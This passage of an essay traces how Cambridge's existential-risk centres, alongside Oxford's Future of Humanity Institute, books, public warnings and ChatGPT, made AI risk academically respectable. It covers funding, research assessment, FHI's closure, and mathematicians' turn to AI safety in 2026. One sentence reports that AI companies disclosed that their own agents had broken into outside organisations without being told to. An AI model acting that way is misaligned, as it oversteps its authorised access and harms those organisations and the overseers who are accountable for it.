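This is the most direct evidence in the Cambridge story that a person's standing brought in money, because there is a donor, a gift and a stated reason for it. One can only guess what effect the famous names had in the cases of Hawking's speech and the list of advisers. The university's fundraisers wrote the account and wanted to flatter both men, but they had no obvious reason to invent the connection.

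Feinberg must have had reasons to give besides his respect for Rees. The two men were friends, and Feinberg had become "increasingly concerned about the risks to civilisation". He listed floods, solar flares, pandemics, "AI run amok", nuclear confrontations and climate change. Rees was famous long before 2012, so Feinberg's respect for him did not come from CSER. But the centre did give Feinberg somewhere to send the money. He described it as an opportunity to do something about his worries, and without a centre at Cambridge he might have given more to physics instead.

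Rees accurately called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". An endowed chair gives the subject a permanent place at Cambridge even if CSER closes. In *An Investment in Civilization*, an account from Cambridge in America, the university's American fundraising arm, Amadae hoped that other donors would match Feinberg's generosity. The founders had also looked to philanthropists for support in 2012.

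### Cambridge's case to the research assessors

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the periodic assessment of research at British universities. Panels made up mostly of academics grade each university's work subject by subject, and public bodies use the grades to share out roughly £2 billion of research funding a year. In the 2021 exercise, a quarter of the grade depended on "impact", the difference research had made outside universities. Each submission included a few case studies to demonstrate it.

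Cambridge's philosophy submission included one case study on CSER and another on CFI. The choice matters because money and prestige depended on it. If the university's philosophers had thought the centres an embarrassment, they could have submitted something else. They were content for colleagues from rival universities to judge Cambridge philosophy partly on its work on existential risk. But philosophers seldom have ministers and technology companies to cite, and the two centres had been building such contacts for years, so the rules may have influenced the choice as much as enthusiasm for the subject did.

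The CSER case study, *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, draws on research by Price and colleagues. Cambridge claimed that CSER had been "at the forefront" of a developing area, citing two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors. The university also said that CSER had created a parliamentary group for future generations and influenced the Future of Life Institute, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Global Challenges Foundation, which commissioned two reports from CSER in 2019.

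These documents are advocacy. A university writes them to win marks and chooses its own witnesses, and nobody consults people who were unimpressed. The Future of Life Institute's president was the witness for CSER's influence on that institute. The witness for the parliamentary group worked for its secretariat, which CSER had hosted in the group's first year. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, vouched for the work with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and by January 2025 he was on CSER's advisory board. They may all have been right, but they were supporters of the project, so their praise does not show that sceptics had been persuaded.

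Some of the claims gave Cambridge too much credit. In 2018 researchers at CSER, FHI and elsewhere published a report on malicious uses of AI, urging more caution about publishing dangerous research. Early the next year OpenAI delayed the release of some results, which Cambridge described as "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". But OpenAI employees had helped write the report, so the company was partly following its own staff's advice.

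CFI's case study cites a more independent source, the senior civil servant Cora Govett, who wrote that Cave had made "a real difference" to the design of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Cambridge conceded that CFI was only one of many organisations that had lobbied for such a body. The chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation also praised CFI for helping to shape the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, though the foundation was one of CFI's funders.

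Neither case study contains much about AI risk in Tallinn's sense. CSER's main AI example concerned people misusing the technology. The dangers Cambridge listed for CFI ranged from opaque algorithms to the undermining of democracy. The closest either case study came to loss of control was a claim that a February 2018 workshop had influenced OpenAI's charter. The charter, published that April, warns against a competitive race to build advanced AI. Cambridge cited the charter itself as evidence but provided no statement from OpenAI about where the idea had come from.

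The REF published grades for whole submissions, not individual case studies, so outsiders cannot tell how the panel judged either centre. The submission shows that Cambridge's philosophers thought work on existential risk would impress their peers, but not whether they were right.

### Why "global risk"?

Cambridge's terms for these risks have become milder. The 2012 announcement referred to "extinction-level" risks. Templeton's first programme was about "extreme technological risk" and its second about "global risk", the phrase that now appears in the titles of the MPhil, the PhD, the assistant professorships and the chair. CSER has kept "existential" in its name, but the newer and more lasting commitments do not use the word.

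Templeton describes global risks as those "whose impact cannot be contained in individual regions or industries". A banking crisis or an ordinary pandemic would qualify. "Global risk" is an even broader term than "global catastrophic risk", and a professor can accept a post in it without having any view about human extinction.

The new titles may be mostly a change of name. When Cambridge advertised for lecturers, it called the MPhil "the world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies", and both degrees cover existential risk. A student hoping to work for a government or a consultancy would probably rather have "global risk" on a CV. If the new name lets people study extinction at Cambridge without seeming eccentric, the founders' successors have achieved a good part of what Price wanted.

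But the subject matter has broadened along with the name. The MPhil covers AI, nuclear conflict, pandemics and natural disasters, and its first two lecturers are an epidemiologist and a scholar of AI's effects on institutions. Cambridge has accepted a broad subject in which scholars may study extinction, with AI as one of several possible causes.

Cambridge was evidently willing to put "AI" in titles. It has degrees in the ethics of AI, and the institute recently appointed assistant professors in "Trustworthy AI" and the "Social Science of AI". But neither these titles nor the ones that mention risk connect AI with catastrophe. Judging by its name, the Rees Feinberg chair could go to an expert on superintelligence or on volcanoes.

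## Evidence from comparison: Oxford's institute and other causes of acceptance

Cambridge was one of several influences that made AI risk more respectable after 2012. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been founded seven years earlier at an equally famous university, and a bestselling book, celebrity warnings and technical progress also changed people's minds. Comparing the Cambridge centres with these other causes is the best available test of how much the centres mattered, but it is a rough one because a few people, such as Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were involved in several of them.

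### Oxford's head start

Bostrom had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy, without a professorship or a wide reputation. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough describes how Bostrom found a patron in James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who in 2005 gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift funded Bostrom and a few researchers for three years.

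FHI was short of money at first. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work. They wrote many, including 40 journal papers in less than two years. By 2016 FHI had received a total of about £4.2 million from Martin's school at Oxford, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors, less than half of what CFI got from Leverhulme in one award.

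Oxford gave Yudkowsky's ideas an academic platform before Cambridge did. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom later wrote a paper with him. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) sees their co-authorship as a symbol of these unorthodox ideas entering academia. In January 2011, nearly two years before Cambridge announced CSER, FHI held a conference on AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there for his newly founded company, DeepMind, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants.

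FHI's staff also tried to reach AI researchers by publishing at AI conferences. According to Sandberg, they began doing so because practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's ratings, and led alignment research at OpenAI. Engineers could respect that kind of work regardless of which university it came from.

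After *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, FHI's income rose sharply. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and, in Ough's account, had outgrown the faculty that housed it.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. Negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, but researchers left, and FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. Its biggest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

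Former staff mostly blame bureaucracy. Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the Future of Humanity Institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In its closing statement, the institute referred to "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, quoted Bostrom on a "pressure to conform".

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more practical reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

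FHI caused some of the trouble itself, as several of its people admit. Sandberg writes that they didn't put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Sean_o_h and worked at FHI before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He directs an AI programme at Cambridge, so he is not a neutral judge of the two universities. Ough heard about staff who travelled without risk assessments, and about a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the bills. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which was badly received.

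In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology along with a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began about two years before he published it, and according to Bostrom the university said the email had played no part in the closure. A contributor to the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had advised on a review of FHI's position at Oxford, wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

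The faculty probably did not object to existential risk as a subject, since it also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which dealt with similarly big questions and outlasted FHI. Ough calls that institute "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance. But the philosophers do not seem to have admired FHI's work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". If that is right, FHI had not won over its closest colleagues after nearly two decades in the same faculty.

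Nearly all of these witnesses worked at FHI or sympathised with it. The chair of the faculty declined to talk to Ough, and the magazine that published his article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. The faculty's administrators might describe the 308 emails very differently.

### What Cambridge did differently

CSER's founders were much more senior than Bostrom, who had to build his reputation at Oxford from a junior post. Price held a chair and Rees had been master of Trinity. Their seniority must have helped CSER with committees, and it certainly helped with Feinberg, who endowed a chair out of respect for Rees. It helped less with the daily running of the centre, because the founders had other jobs and FHI's own administrator did that work.

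The two universities also housed their centres differently. FHI belonged to a single faculty, and Sandberg says it could almost never appoint senior scholars from outside philosophy. At Cambridge, an interdisciplinary research centre helped write the Leverhulme proposal, and the institute that now contains CSER and CFI belongs to a School rather than a single faculty. This left CSER and CFI less dependent on the goodwill of people in one discipline.

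FHI had a narrower outlook than CSER but hardly a narrower range of subjects. Its staff wrote about brain emulation, extraterrestrials and insurance as well as AI. They shared an intellectual style, which Bostrom tried to protect by sparing them teaching and other ordinary academic duties. CSER's staff now teach and examine for a master's degree. This takes time from research, but it gives Cambridge a reason to keep them that Oxford never had with FHI.

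CSER has had no public dispute with Cambridge comparable to FHI's with Oxford, but that may be because it caused its university less trouble. It never had a £13 million grant to spend quickly. Its place at Cambridge was also still not secure in 2024. With only two universities and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The cases are also not fully independent, since FHI shared in the Leverhulme award.

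FHI benefited greatly from Oxford's name but got little support from its hosts. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, several of his colleagues spoke to Parliament, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book at the UN General Assembly in 2021, when the freeze was already in force. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that at Oxford the institute's "unusual proclivities" were "shielded from ridicule". Staff valued the connection enough to hesitate over leaving the university even when they felt it was stifling them. But outsiders' growing regard for FHI did not persuade the faculty to renew staff contracts.

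The subject easily survived FHI's closure. In its closing statement, the institute noted that leading AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits had taken up topics that once "struggled to eke out a precarious existence" at the edge of one philosophy department. By 2024, AI risk no longer needed an Oxford affiliation, whatever it had gained from one in 2005.

### From *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement

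Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the strongest alternative to Cambridge as a cause of acceptance in the early years. Bostrom argued in it that creating machines far more intelligent than people would probably be humanity's last decisive act, for good or ill. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. These readers had the money and the engineers to act on it. The book grew out of a chapter that Bostrom began in 2009, without Cambridge's involvement, so CSER can at most have helped to prepare its audience.

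Hawking and Musk took the argument to a much larger public. In May 2014 Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. In October Musk said that AI researchers were "summoning the demon"; Sandberg had earlier complained of people grouping AI risk with demons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

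CSER was connected to these warnings. Hawking was one of its advisers, and the *Independent* article listed the centre among four institutes doing serious research on the problem. Two years before CFI opened, CSER's existence made it easier to present the worry as a field of study with an institutional home. But Hawking hardly needed CSER's help to get press coverage.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. It published an open letter calling for research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial", which thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers. The letter did not mention extinction, so signing it was a weak sign of agreement with Tallinn. But the letter made safety research something a respectable computer scientist could publicly support. Musk then gave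 $10 million for grants, which Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round.

Cambridge may have had some of its influence through the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn co-founded both the institute and CSER, and the institute's president later vouched for CSER's influence on it. However, AI researchers' attitudes were changing at about the same time for the technical reasons that Selman gave. AI had begun to work, so a conference on its dangers was bound to go better than it would have before.

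Russell had a standing in AI that the Cambridge founders lacked. He co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and in 2016 he founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to keep AI systems under human control. Frickel and Gross would expect dissent from someone like him to carry weight. His interest did not come from Cambridge alone, if at all, since he gave the main address at an FHI conference in Oxford in 2013. But Sandberg's history includes a photograph of him in Berlin in September 2014 with Bostrom, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Berkeley later shared in CFI's posts. So Cambridge gave Russell like-minded colleagues and a little help, though Open Philanthropy provided most of the money for his centre.

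The largest change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Leslie (2023), in *A.I. risk for dummies*, linked the renewed interest in AI to the program's "startling advances". He wrote this days after about a thousand people, including Musk, had signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, revealed that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said that, because of the technology's progress, he no longer thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

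By the end of that month Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, which came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Tallinn was one of several hundred other signatories. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan disagreed with the statement, but wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that 2023 was the year the risk "went mainstream", and noted that Downing Street and the White House had both raised it.

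The computer scientist Andrew Ng's response illustrates the effect of the signatures. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he discussed the statement with his readers even though he did not find the argument compelling, and mentioned that AI scientists he really respected had signed it. This is exactly the borrowed prestige Price had imagined in 2012, except that it came from computer scientists.

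The timing favours technology over Cambridge as the main cause of acceptance. When AI risk became a mainstream subject, CSER had existed in some form for more than ten years and ChatGPT for about six months. But technical progress does not determine what people worry about, and ChatGPT could have prompted a debate only about cheating, jobs and copyright. The debate also covered extinction partly because Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell and others had spent years working out an argument about it, which newcomers could pick up at once. CSER and CFI helped to keep that argument in circulation, but they were two of perhaps half a dozen organisations doing so, and FHI had contributed more of its content.

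### Timothy Gowers in 2026

Timothy Gowers is a very good test of whether the centres made AI risk a pressing subject for Cambridge scholars in general, because he had every opportunity to become interested in it through them. He won the Fields Medal in mathematics in 1998 and has long been a fellow of Trinity, the college that Rees led until 2012. AGMAI, a group that advises AI companies on their dealings with mathematicians, lists him under both Cambridge and the Collège de France in Paris.

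In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, written in the autumn of 2026, Gowers (2026) says that until recently climate change was his "anxiety of choice", and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI. He had discussed it with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released, but he now says that he offered little more than the objections everybody thinks of first.

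He traces the change to Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and then announced at a press conference that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. The year before, he had published a paper with Andrew Critch classifying the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. Gowers describes him as giving up mathematical research. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) says instead that he was taking leave from Toronto and wanted to apply mathematical methods to AI.

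In September Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will be based near San Francisco, is independent of universities and companies, and will bypass peer review when that speeds publication. Gowers accepted because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he should be. He also cites Tsimerman's point that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This closely resembles Price's reasoning about when a warning deserves investigation, though Gowers may never have read Price.

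Two other things then pushed him further. One was what he calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. He found some aspects of the incident disturbing. BetaKit had reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations without being explicitly told to.

The other was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which a fellow mathematician gave him at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. Yudkowsky's writing had also converted Tallinn, in 2007, and in both cases it reached an influential new reader without going through a university.

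Mathematicians had another reason to pay attention that autumn. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training in late August had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. According to Gowers, Tsimerman moved partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

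Gowers's story counts against a strong version of the Cambridge claim. Fourteen years of CSER had not led Gowers, a Cambridge scholar, to study the question, but a colleague with a Fields Medal did so in a few weeks. The story also fits Price's theory of reputation traps rather badly. Gowers says he was afraid that he might come to believe the argument and then have to do something about it, and he does not say that he feared for his standing.

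One man's recollection cannot show much more than that. People remember a friend giving them a book better than they remember a subject gradually coming to seem reasonable. Gowers knew that "a lot of very intelligent people" took the risk seriously, so he already had some respect for the idea before he spent time on it, and Cambridge may have been one source of that respect. Cambridge could also have had an indirect influence. For example, Critch has worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and Berkeley was a partner in CFI. Mathematicians in 2026 are also an unusual group, because they have just watched machines solve their hardest problems.

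Tsimerman's prestige did not protect him completely either. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports harsh criticism of his move. Working on AI safety could evidently still bring a scholar criticism, although a mathematician might well object to OpenAI, or to losing a talented colleague, without thinking the subject disreputable.

### What would have happened otherwise?

If nobody had opened a centre at Cambridge, *Superintelligence*, ChatGPT and Hinton's warnings would almost certainly have come anyway, and probably the Puerto Rico conference too. CSER's papers, its special issue of *Futures*, the master's degree and the chair would not exist. Leverhulme might have spent its £10 million on AI elsewhere or on another subject. The centre's effect is hardest to judge for 2012 to 2014, when so few respectable institutions worked on the subject that one more could have made a real difference.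 Price, looking back, also claimed some influence most clearly for those years.

The headlines of 2012 suggest that a similar centre at an obscure university would have attracted much less press. It might have done much the same research, since Baum and Denkenberger became the field's most prolific authors without a famous university. Neither claim has been tested. Rees and Hawking would have added prestige to a centre anywhere, and they also contributed to Cambridge's own prestige, so the effect of the university's name is very difficult to separate from the effect of theirs. Feinberg's gift, for example, went to Cambridge because of Rees.

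The same people could also have done without a centre. Tallinn partly did, and the Future of Life Institute, which had no university behind it, organised both the 2015 letter and the call for a pause. According to Sandberg, FHI's AI governance team flourished after leaving Oxford, although it kept the reputation it had made there. Tsimerman's institute is too young to judge, but it recruited Gowers before it had held any seminars. Well-connected people can evidently win attention for AI risk on their own, but they cannot award the master's degrees and doctorates that young academics need for a career.

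The evidence is therefore good enough to show that having a centre made a difference to degrees, posts and papers. It can distinguish the effect of a famous university from that of an obscure one only for press coverage and, more doubtfully, donations. It cannot show whether AI researchers' opinions would have been different under any of the three alternatives. Those opinions shifted most visibly after ChatGPT, when the people publicly supporting the cause were other AI researchers.

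## Whether the prestige was worth the loss of focus

Most researchers at the Cambridge centres did not study whether AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Estimates of the share of CSER's effort that went to AI risk range from about a seventh to nearly a half, and CFI's share was probably lower. This was a large loss if the rest of the money and staff could have gone to AI-safety research instead, but most of them probably could not have.

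### How much of the work was on AI risk

CSER's staff have studied a very wide range of subjects, including volcanoes, pandemics, the resilience of infrastructure and the international bodies responsible for each kind of catastrophe. The philosopher S. J. Beard works on the ethics of the long-term future and, in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, discussed how climate change could cause a global catastrophe. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* lists advice to the European Union on AI ethics and to the US government on controlling new technologies, along with a November 2019 event in Parliament on pandemics. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, the public lectures planned for the following spring were on sustainable finance and on measuring social welfare, including the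 view that benefits to the worst-off should count for more.

CSER's work on AI was mostly about policy and strategy, not engineering. For example, it offers outsiders a simulation called Intelligence Rising, in which players act out possible futures of AI.

The AI share can be estimated by counting the researchers whose main listed topic is AI. One of the seven researchers on Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2016 list qualifies, or 14%. Adding Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and generously counting all their time as AI work, makes it three out of nine. A donor who published a comparison of AI-safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 made a higher estimate. In 2017 this donor put CSER's annual budget at about £750,000 and thought a bit less than half of it went on AI risk, but did not explain the figure.

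A third count, in Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), sorts CSER's researchers by whether he considered their work valuable for the long-term future. After skimming their past work, he classed about five as "aligned" and around 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", and was uncertain about four. That makes 22% aligned, but this isn't the share working on AI, because the five could include a good researcher on engineered pandemics and the 14 could include an unproductive one on AI. About 30% is a reasonable round figure for CSER's AI share, though it could easily be wrong by half.

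Little of CFI's work, all of which concerned AI, dealt with extinction. Its researchers studied how stories and pictures shape people's ideas about AI, why people become too trusting of automated systems they are supposed to supervise, and how to explain an algorithm's decisions to the people affected. In the "kinds of intelligence" project, they compared machines with animals such as crows and octopuses, whose intelligence differs from that of humans. The project produced a set of tests for AI systems based on animal experiments.

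In 2020 the same donor summarised the eight publications led by CFI researchers that seemed most relevant to AI safety, and labelled five as being about near-term issues. If every paper without that label counts towards AI risk, the share is three in eight, or 38%. A stricter reader would also exclude the paper on animal tests and another whose main examples were near-term, leaving one in eight. The share across CFI's whole output must have been lower still, because the donor had left out the less relevant papers.

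CFI's executive director, Stephen Cave, had different priorities from Tallinn's. In *AI* (Armstrong, 2017), an interview he gave five months after the centre opened, he said he didn't "lie awake at night worried that robots" would break down the door with a machine gun. He thought there was at least as big a risk that the public would turn against AI, as many people had turned against genetically modified crops, and lose its enormous benefits. He also worried that people would forget how to do things for themselves. A family doctor might end up typing symptoms into a computer and reading out the answer, and a prosperous society might leave its members with no meaningful work.

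Cave said that machines would not take over by knocking down doors, which left open the possibility that they might do so in another way. But readers of the interview would not have guessed that CFI grew out of a centre for the study of extinction. By contrast, Price, CFI's academic director, wrote in *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016) that most AI specialists thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not within the century. By 2023 Cave was directing the institute that contains both centres. In the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, he compared AI with the last industrial revolution, which he said had fuelled communism, fascism, colonial expansion and climate change. These are grave dangers, but they come from what people do with machines.

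### Donors who wanted AI-safety research

The donor's yearly comparisons contain a fairly detailed case against CSER. At the end of 2016, four years after the founders announced the centre, its website carried no published research. CSER said that several papers were in peer review and that hiring had been difficult. The disappointed donor gave instead to FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The donor did credit CSER with helping to win the £10 million for CFI, and considered this a good return on its money. But CFI might also have trouble finding staff, as CSER had.

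The donor objected less to CSER's breadth than to its low output. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum's organisation, also works on nuclear war and food shortages, yet it was one of the two main recipients of the donor's money in 2017. It had spent only about $117,000 that year and had published a great deal. CSER had several times the budget and had produced much less. Some of the complaint was therefore about how slowly a new university centre hires people and gets papers through review, which would also have slowed a centre devoted entirely to AI.

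The assessments improved as CSER published more. In 2021 the donor described a paper from the centre, by Hua and Belfield, as excellent. The paper examined OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other company that came close to building human-level AI, and argued that keeping the promise might break European competition law. A computer scientist could easily miss this problem for AI safety. Both Cambridge centres ranked near the top in Riedel and Deibel's count of citations to non-technical research on AI safety between 2016 and 2020.

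Sempere was much harsher. He thought too many of CSER's staff were working on things he did not expect to be valuable, and he would have preferred a parliamentary group for future generations to take its outside advice from FHI. CSER's broad range of subjects lowered its standing with donors like him. He labelled his verdict an "unmitigated inside view", and commenters called it "almost unfairly subjective". He later explained that CSER's leaders were probably better informed than he was, and that he had not taken their opinion into account.

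He also noticed that so many organisations concerned with the long-term future had recruited famous advisers that he learned less than he might have from seeing a name such as Elon Musk or Nick Bostrom. CSER's list of advisers had impressed journalists, but as a donor who had seen several such lists, he gave it little weight.

All of these judgements rest on the assumption that a more focused organisation would have used the money well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute focused closely on AI safety and spent roughly $7.5 million in 2020. That December it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had disappointed and that it was winding the work down. Research on a new and difficult problem often fails, so this is not a sign of incompetence. But moving money from volcano research to AI safety would not necessarily have made AI much safer.

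### The case for a broad centre

Defenders of CSER can reply that nobody was offering the same money for a narrower centre. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for work on technological and global risks, Leverhulme for AI in general, and Feinberg for a chair covering risks from solar flares to nuclear war. None had proposed to fund a Cambridge institute on superintelligence, and the university might have refused one, since some of its staff had found Tallinn's lecture in early 2012 too "way out".

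This reply is weaker for later years. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016 with more than $5 million in initial funding. By then a leading university would evidently accept a centre focused narrowly on AI safety, at least from someone of Russell's standing in computer science. The Berkeley centre spent about $1.65 million in 2020, roughly 50% more than CSER. It also published much more technical work, although the donor noted that some of it had little to do with existential risk. A centre may have needed a broad focus to gain a university's acceptance in 2012, but by 2016 CSER's breadth was partly due to who its founders were.

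Breadth may also have brought in people who would have avoided an AI-only centre. Sempere, despite his doubts about CSER, described how this can work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It did not hire only supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many AI-safety donors. As a result it grew quickly and found an audience in Congress, and Sempere thought the model could grow further than most. The drawback, he thought, was that the new staff might not share the movement's concern for the long-term future.

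The best evidence for this effect at Cambridge is a few individual cases. José Hernández-Orallo, an established AI researcher who had worked for years on measuring intelligence, joined CFI's animal project and then wrote about AI safety with researchers from CSER. Jess Whittlestone moved from CFI to CSER in 2020 and, with a co-author from the AI company Anthropic, urged governments to monitor AI development. This is roughly the path Tallinn predicted in his "gateway drugs" remark, but both of them started in AI. Similar moves by epidemiologists or climate scientists would much better support including their subjects.

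A broad centre also supplied work that donors neglected. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes donors' efforts as unusually focused on technical problems, such as explaining what happens inside an AI model, at the expense of social ones. CSER's lawyers and political scientists were less likely to duplicate existing work than another team of engineers would have been. This is a good argument for employing lawyers to work on AI, but it does little to justify employing volcanologists to study other risks.

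The most ambitious defence is that breadth is the right approach in itself, because catastrophes make one another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a severe political crisis in the coming decades. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% without a crisis and 10% with one, because frightened governments take more risks. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 6%. If peacemakers and climate scientists halved the chance of the crisis, they would reduce this to 5.5%, removing about a twelfth of the AI risk without any research on AI.

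That would be a substantial benefit, but halving the chance of a world crisis is a lot to expect of a research centre. The argument also supports some subjects much better than others. War between nuclear powers could plausibly lead governments to hand over control to machines they do not understand, whereas the connection between a volcanic eruption and superintelligence is less obvious. Anyone who justifies breadth this way should be able to say which catastrophes interact with AI, and should put most of the effort into those.

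### Did Cambridge lend its authority to speculation?

Other critics think the centres did too much for AI risk, with a famous university and a few famous men giving a speculative idea more authority than it deserved. A writer in Prospect saw no particular reason to give much credence to Hawking's or Musk's warnings, since neither was an expert in AI, but was far more respectful towards Russell.

CFI's launch shows how this can happen even at a centre with a moderate agenda. Hawking's speech covered much more than rogue machines, but *Will AI spell the end of humanity?*, an article in The Conversation prompted by the speech, opened with the end of humanity and then discussed whether superintelligent machines were close. CFI's staff were going to spend most of their time on other questions, but its launch brought the most frightening one more news coverage.

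If the underlying claim is wrong, the authority was wasted or even did harm. Sceptics writing in Noema thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely, and said AI researchers were far from agreed that superintelligence was even possible. They also noted that the AI models of the time were easily fooled. Models have improved enormously since then, so that observation is less reassuring now, but whether a very capable machine would turn on people is still an open question.

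The criticism about authority and the donors' complaint about focus could both be right, even though one side thinks Cambridge did too much for AI risk and the other too little. In 2016 the university's name was helping to make AI risk sound credible, while only one of the seven researchers on CSER's list was working on it. A centre more narrowly focused on AI risk would have given readers better reasons to trust the argument, or discovered sooner that it was weak.

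Prospect's point about expertise was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because many leading AI scientists have since given the same warning. It also affects only how much weight to give Hawking's word. If he had good reasons, they were good whoever stated them, and someone without time to examine them can reasonably wait to hear from Russell or Hinton.

The charge that existential risk took attention from present harms, which Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature* have both made, fits Cambridge rather badly. CFI grew out of CSER, and most of its £10 million seems to have gone on bias, transparency, public attitudes and other subjects that these critics want people to study. In this case, worry about extinction helped to pay for research on present harms. (Leverhulme might have funded such research anyway, through some other university.)

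Like money, ministers' time is limited, and a meeting about superintelligence may displace one about automated welfare decisions. Nobody has measured whether the Cambridge centres had that effect. The examples Cambridge gave to the national research assessors suggest that its researchers mostly talked to officials about misuse, ethics and regulation, so they probably crowded out Gebru's concerns only a little, if at all.

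### A criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), one of the most searching critiques of their own subject. They agreed that the study of extinction is vital and overdue, but objected to the "techno-utopian approach", their name for the set of moral ideas on which Bostrom and others had founded it.

They identified three such ideas. Transhumanists think it would be good if people became beings with far longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, and count a happy person who might exist in a million years as much as one alive today. Strong longtermists believe that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever will have the best effects on the very distant future.

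Together, these ideas can make almost any present concern look small. One low estimate is that 10<sup>16</sup> people could be born even if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or ten million, lives on average. A donor who trusts this calculation would prefer that reduction to saving a million people now. Bostrom's estimates for a civilisation of simulated minds spread across space go as high as 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

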